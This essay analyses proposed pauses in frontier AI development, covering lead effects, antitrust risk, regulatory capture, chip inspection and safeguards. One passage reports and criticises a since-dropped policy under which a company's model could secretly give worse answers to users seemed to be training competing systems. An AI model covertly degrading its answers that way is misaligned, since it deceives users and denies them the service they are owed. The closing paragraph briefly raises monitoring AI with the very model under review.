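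Lifland would take the gamble that Amodei refuses. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead, which is fairly close to what Amodei wants to do now.

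## Would a pause spread power or concentrate it?

During a pause, the companies already ahead would keep their models, chips and customers while everyone else waited, so a pause meant to prevent a concentration of power could end up protecting one. Whether it did would depend on which activities it stopped and who had to comply.

### Four pauses compared

Suppose two labs advance at the same rate, with Lab A at 30 months of progress and Lab B at 24. Both sell their newest models, so the best public model is also at 30. A government programme has a copy of A's model, so it starts at 30 too. The table shows everyone's position six months later.

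| Rule for the six months | Lab A | Lab B | Best public model | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 36 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Halt to all training | 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Cap at A's starting level | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt to public releases only | 36 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Halt to training, state programme exempt | 30 | 24 | 30 | 36 |

A full halt keeps A's lead at six months. Under a cap, B can keep training until it reaches A's level, which closes the gap, though a three-month cap would close only half of it. If only public releases stop, each lab's staff end up with a model six months newer than the one their customers have. If the state programme is exempt, it finishes six months ahead of A and a year ahead of B.

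Real labs wouldn't stand still like this. During a full halt, A could keep selling its model, spend the money on chips and extend its lead once training resumed. Meanwhile, B could work out A's methods or hire its engineers. A halt to releases might widen the gap between the labs, because B could no longer distil A's newest models.

The 2023 open letter asked for something close to the cap. GPT-4 was the best model at the time, so OpenAI would have had to wait while others caught up. Elon Musk, who founded xAI that month, stood to gain from this, whether or not he had that in mind. The MIRI draft treaty would be closer to the full halt, because its training limit is so low that a follower couldn't legally train a model to match the leader's.

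A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes could preserve the leading lab's advantage or reduce it, depending on which models it covered. If it applied whenever a company's new model was much better than its last one, the leader and its rivals would all wait and the gap would stay. If it applied only to models much better than any competitor's, only the leader would wait, and its rivals could catch up.

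### Smaller firms and regulatory capture

Americans began arguing about this in earnest in September 2026, after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported for NPR that critics thought a slowdown among the largest companies could strengthen them just as others were trying to catch up. A full halt could well have that effect. But if only the largest companies slowed down, smaller ones could keep training and close the gap, as B does under the cap. The critics' argument therefore requires the slowdown to bind smaller companies too, for instance because the largest companies' private standards become law.

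Waiting is also harder on a small firm. A start-up that has $600 million and spends $50 million a month can last a year without revenue. A six-month halt could use up half of that money, or somewhat less if the firm spent less on chips, while Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the halt.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies would be unlikely to agree to it otherwise, so unfortunately the leaders are most likely to accept the kind of pause that preserves their lead.

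David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years. An agency in charge of a pause could be captured too if it came to trust the companies it already knew and found fault with every newcomer.

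In October Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

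He has a good point about the number. An H100 chip running at half speed does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs around $11 million, which many start-ups can raise and which is less than 1% of the projected $1.5 billion for a frontier training run in 2026.

An article in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare small companies that aren't at the frontier. Anthropic's framework would review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with tests of models' abilities, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the reviews could move the thresholds either way, because improving training methods give regulators a reason to lower them if they worry about dangerous models and to raise them if they worry about start-ups.

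The charge of regulatory capture is fair when a company drafts a bill with a threshold this low. It is much weaker against a cap set at the leading company's level, which would hurt that company most, whoever drafted it.

### Would it be a cartel?

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports another of Sacks's objections, that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. A single company doesn't, but if it stops and a rival doesn't, the rival catches up after six months and then takes the lead. Several companies acting together might well need permission, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade.

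Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category.

He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other labs stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the labs have a better defence than if they contracted with one another, but one lab's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement between the labs carries the most legal risk. The notices,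 inspections and penalties that would make it work would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

A safety defense might not succeed in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years litigating the question.

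Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and expect to get less for their money if these products improve more slowly. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to all four companies asking Congress for a law. They rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

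The case looks uncertain. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on the day he published it, but praising an essay isn't obviously a promise to act. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Even that work could have been shared safety research, without any commitment to slow down.

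The suspicion behind the lawsuit is reasonable even if every executive is sincere. Each lab spends billions partly because the others do, so a joint slowdown could save them all money whether or not AI is dangerous. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) highlights the accusation that the labs want antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

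Most of this objection disappears if a law requires the pause, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead (2025) considers this the cleanest solution but sees no sign of such a law. The paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to adapt antitrust policy so that labs could at least test models together and share safety information. There is some precedent for a limited exemption, as in 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let makers of medical supplies coordinate, with a defence against antitrust suits. In each case officials, not just the companies, decide which cooperation is acceptable.

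### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to decide. He especially objects to the plan for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks have supervisors only because the government requires it.

Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator who earns as much will probably depend on funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. This reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

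Karpf wrote this in September, before Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous models. That proposal largely answers the complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic's framework would also forbid financial ties between evaluators and developers, and set up a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one. Neither measure would stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at Anthropic, but bank supervisors are similarly tempted by jobs at the banks they supervise.

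Karpf's broader point still holds because the leading company keeps writing the first draft of the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Officials have shown little interest in writing their own rules. President Trump rejected the September calls and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

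The computer scientist Andy Konwinski worries about a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which its model could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski wants public and charitable money to pay for a shared research centre with enough chips to work at the frontier.

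A cap would give such a centre time to catch up, while a full halt would keep it behind. Konwinski admits it couldn't match the largest labs' budgets, so it would need a long cap or a lot of help.

### What inspectors would have to watch

To enforce a pause by law, officials would need a register of advanced chips, access to the data centres that hold them, and the right to question developers and their staff. They would also have to distinguish training a model from using one, since most proposals let people keep using existing models.

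Scher and colleagues would have inspectors continuously check how chips are used at every registered site. In their draft treaty, they suggest limiting how fast chips can send data to one another. Thousands of chips training a model together have to exchange updates constantly, while chips answering questions mostly send out text. If the training chips had to exchange 2 terabytes after each step over a connection of one gigabit per second, each exchange would take about 4.4 hours, and 100,000 steps would take about 50 years.

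There are ways around this. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a training method that exchanges about 500 times less data, which would cut those 50 years to about five weeks. Modern training also includes long stretches in which a model answers questions and learns from the results, which can look much like ordinary use from outside. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring needs more research.

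Inspectors could measure total chip use and data traffic without reading anyone's conversations or seeing a model's weights. Belfield suggests that they could check randomly chosen chips only for tampering with remote monitoring equipment, which would help protect trade secrets. These checks might be enough to verify a full halt. A cap at the leader's level needs closer inspection, because somebody has to test B's model and decide when it is as good as A's. The cap therefore spreads power among companies but gives officials more discretion over them.

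In the United States, the Commerce Department, which forced two Anthropic models offline with one letter, would be the obvious choice to run a pause. That would give it a say over training as well as exports.

### Do high thresholds keep this power narrow?

They probably do at first. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors visited only data centres with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would have at most 200 sites to visit. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips could in theory mean more than a million sites, although the real number would be far lower because most chips are in large data centres.

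A high threshold protects less as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, the rate the MIRI draft's designers cite, then four years from now about 1,200 chips could do what 100,000 do today. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to cover up to 16,000 sites, even if nobody made another chip.

So high thresholds could keep a pause of a year or two fairly narrow. Supporters of a pause that might last decades have to accept either much wider surveillance or a growing risk that someone trains a banned model.

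### Hidden projects and countries outside

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to detect violations but not how to punish them. It assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on secret AI projects and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. This is sensible, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

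Even at a quarter of the normal rate, a government that secretly kept advancing during a two-year halt would gain six months' worth of normal progress over everyone who obeyed. Satellites make large data centres hard to hide. But by Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China have about eight times the capacity of the Horinger site, and a government could spread chips like these over many ordinary buildings.

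Countries that never sign are in the same position as the exempt state programme. Members could refuse to sell them chips, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China. Withholding chips would slow outsiders down, but it could also convince them that the pause is meant to hold them back. Offering chips or access to models to countries that join might work better.

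The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how difficult such a bargain is. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to build any and got help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. A full halt in AI would similarly preserve the American and Chinese lead over everyone else. Inspections also took a long time to arrange. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement, and that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War.

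### Safeguards and how well they have worked

Nobody has tried any of the following safeguards in an AI pause, though most have some record elsewhere.

A pause that applies only to companies could give armed forces and intelligence agencies the lead, so it should cover them too. Governments usually resist this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes. The best precedent is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and inspections of military data centres are untested.

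California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test is a good way to spare start-ups the paperwork that a single computing threshold would impose on them. But a pause with the same test would exempt low-revenue companies, whose models could be just as dangerous. An investor could also fund an otherwise banned run through a new company with no revenue.

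If inspectors from several countries verified a pause together, using equipment they had all examined beforehand, no single government would control the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency does comparable work at nuclear sites and increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance, but nobody has shown that inspectors could use the same approach to reliably determine what a hundred thousand AI chips are doing.

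Time limits have a mixed record because legislators often renew emergency powers. One of the Patriot Act's main surveillance powers was due to end in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in 2020. Requiring a new vote every six months would at least force supporters of a pause to defend it regularly. Governments could also stagger the restart after a full halt. If lab B resumed training six months before lab A, the two would be level when A restarted, though A would have a strong reason to oppose that rule.

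Court review works only if it is fast. Anthropic won its case in California about five months after the Pentagon's designation, and the June order against its models ended before any judge had ruled. In American courts, a temporary emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it. Under a similar rule, Lutnick's 18-day order would have needed a judge's approval to last past day 14. Judges would need technical advisers, and the company would need to see enough of the evidence to answer it.

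Limits on internal deployment are the least tested. Without them, a lab could halt releases and keep improving the models that only its staff can use. Amodei's November plan would cover internal use, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check whether staff had used a blocked model to design its successor. But if AI does most of a lab's research, no team of evaluators can read all the records without help from AI. The best AI for that may be the model they are checking.
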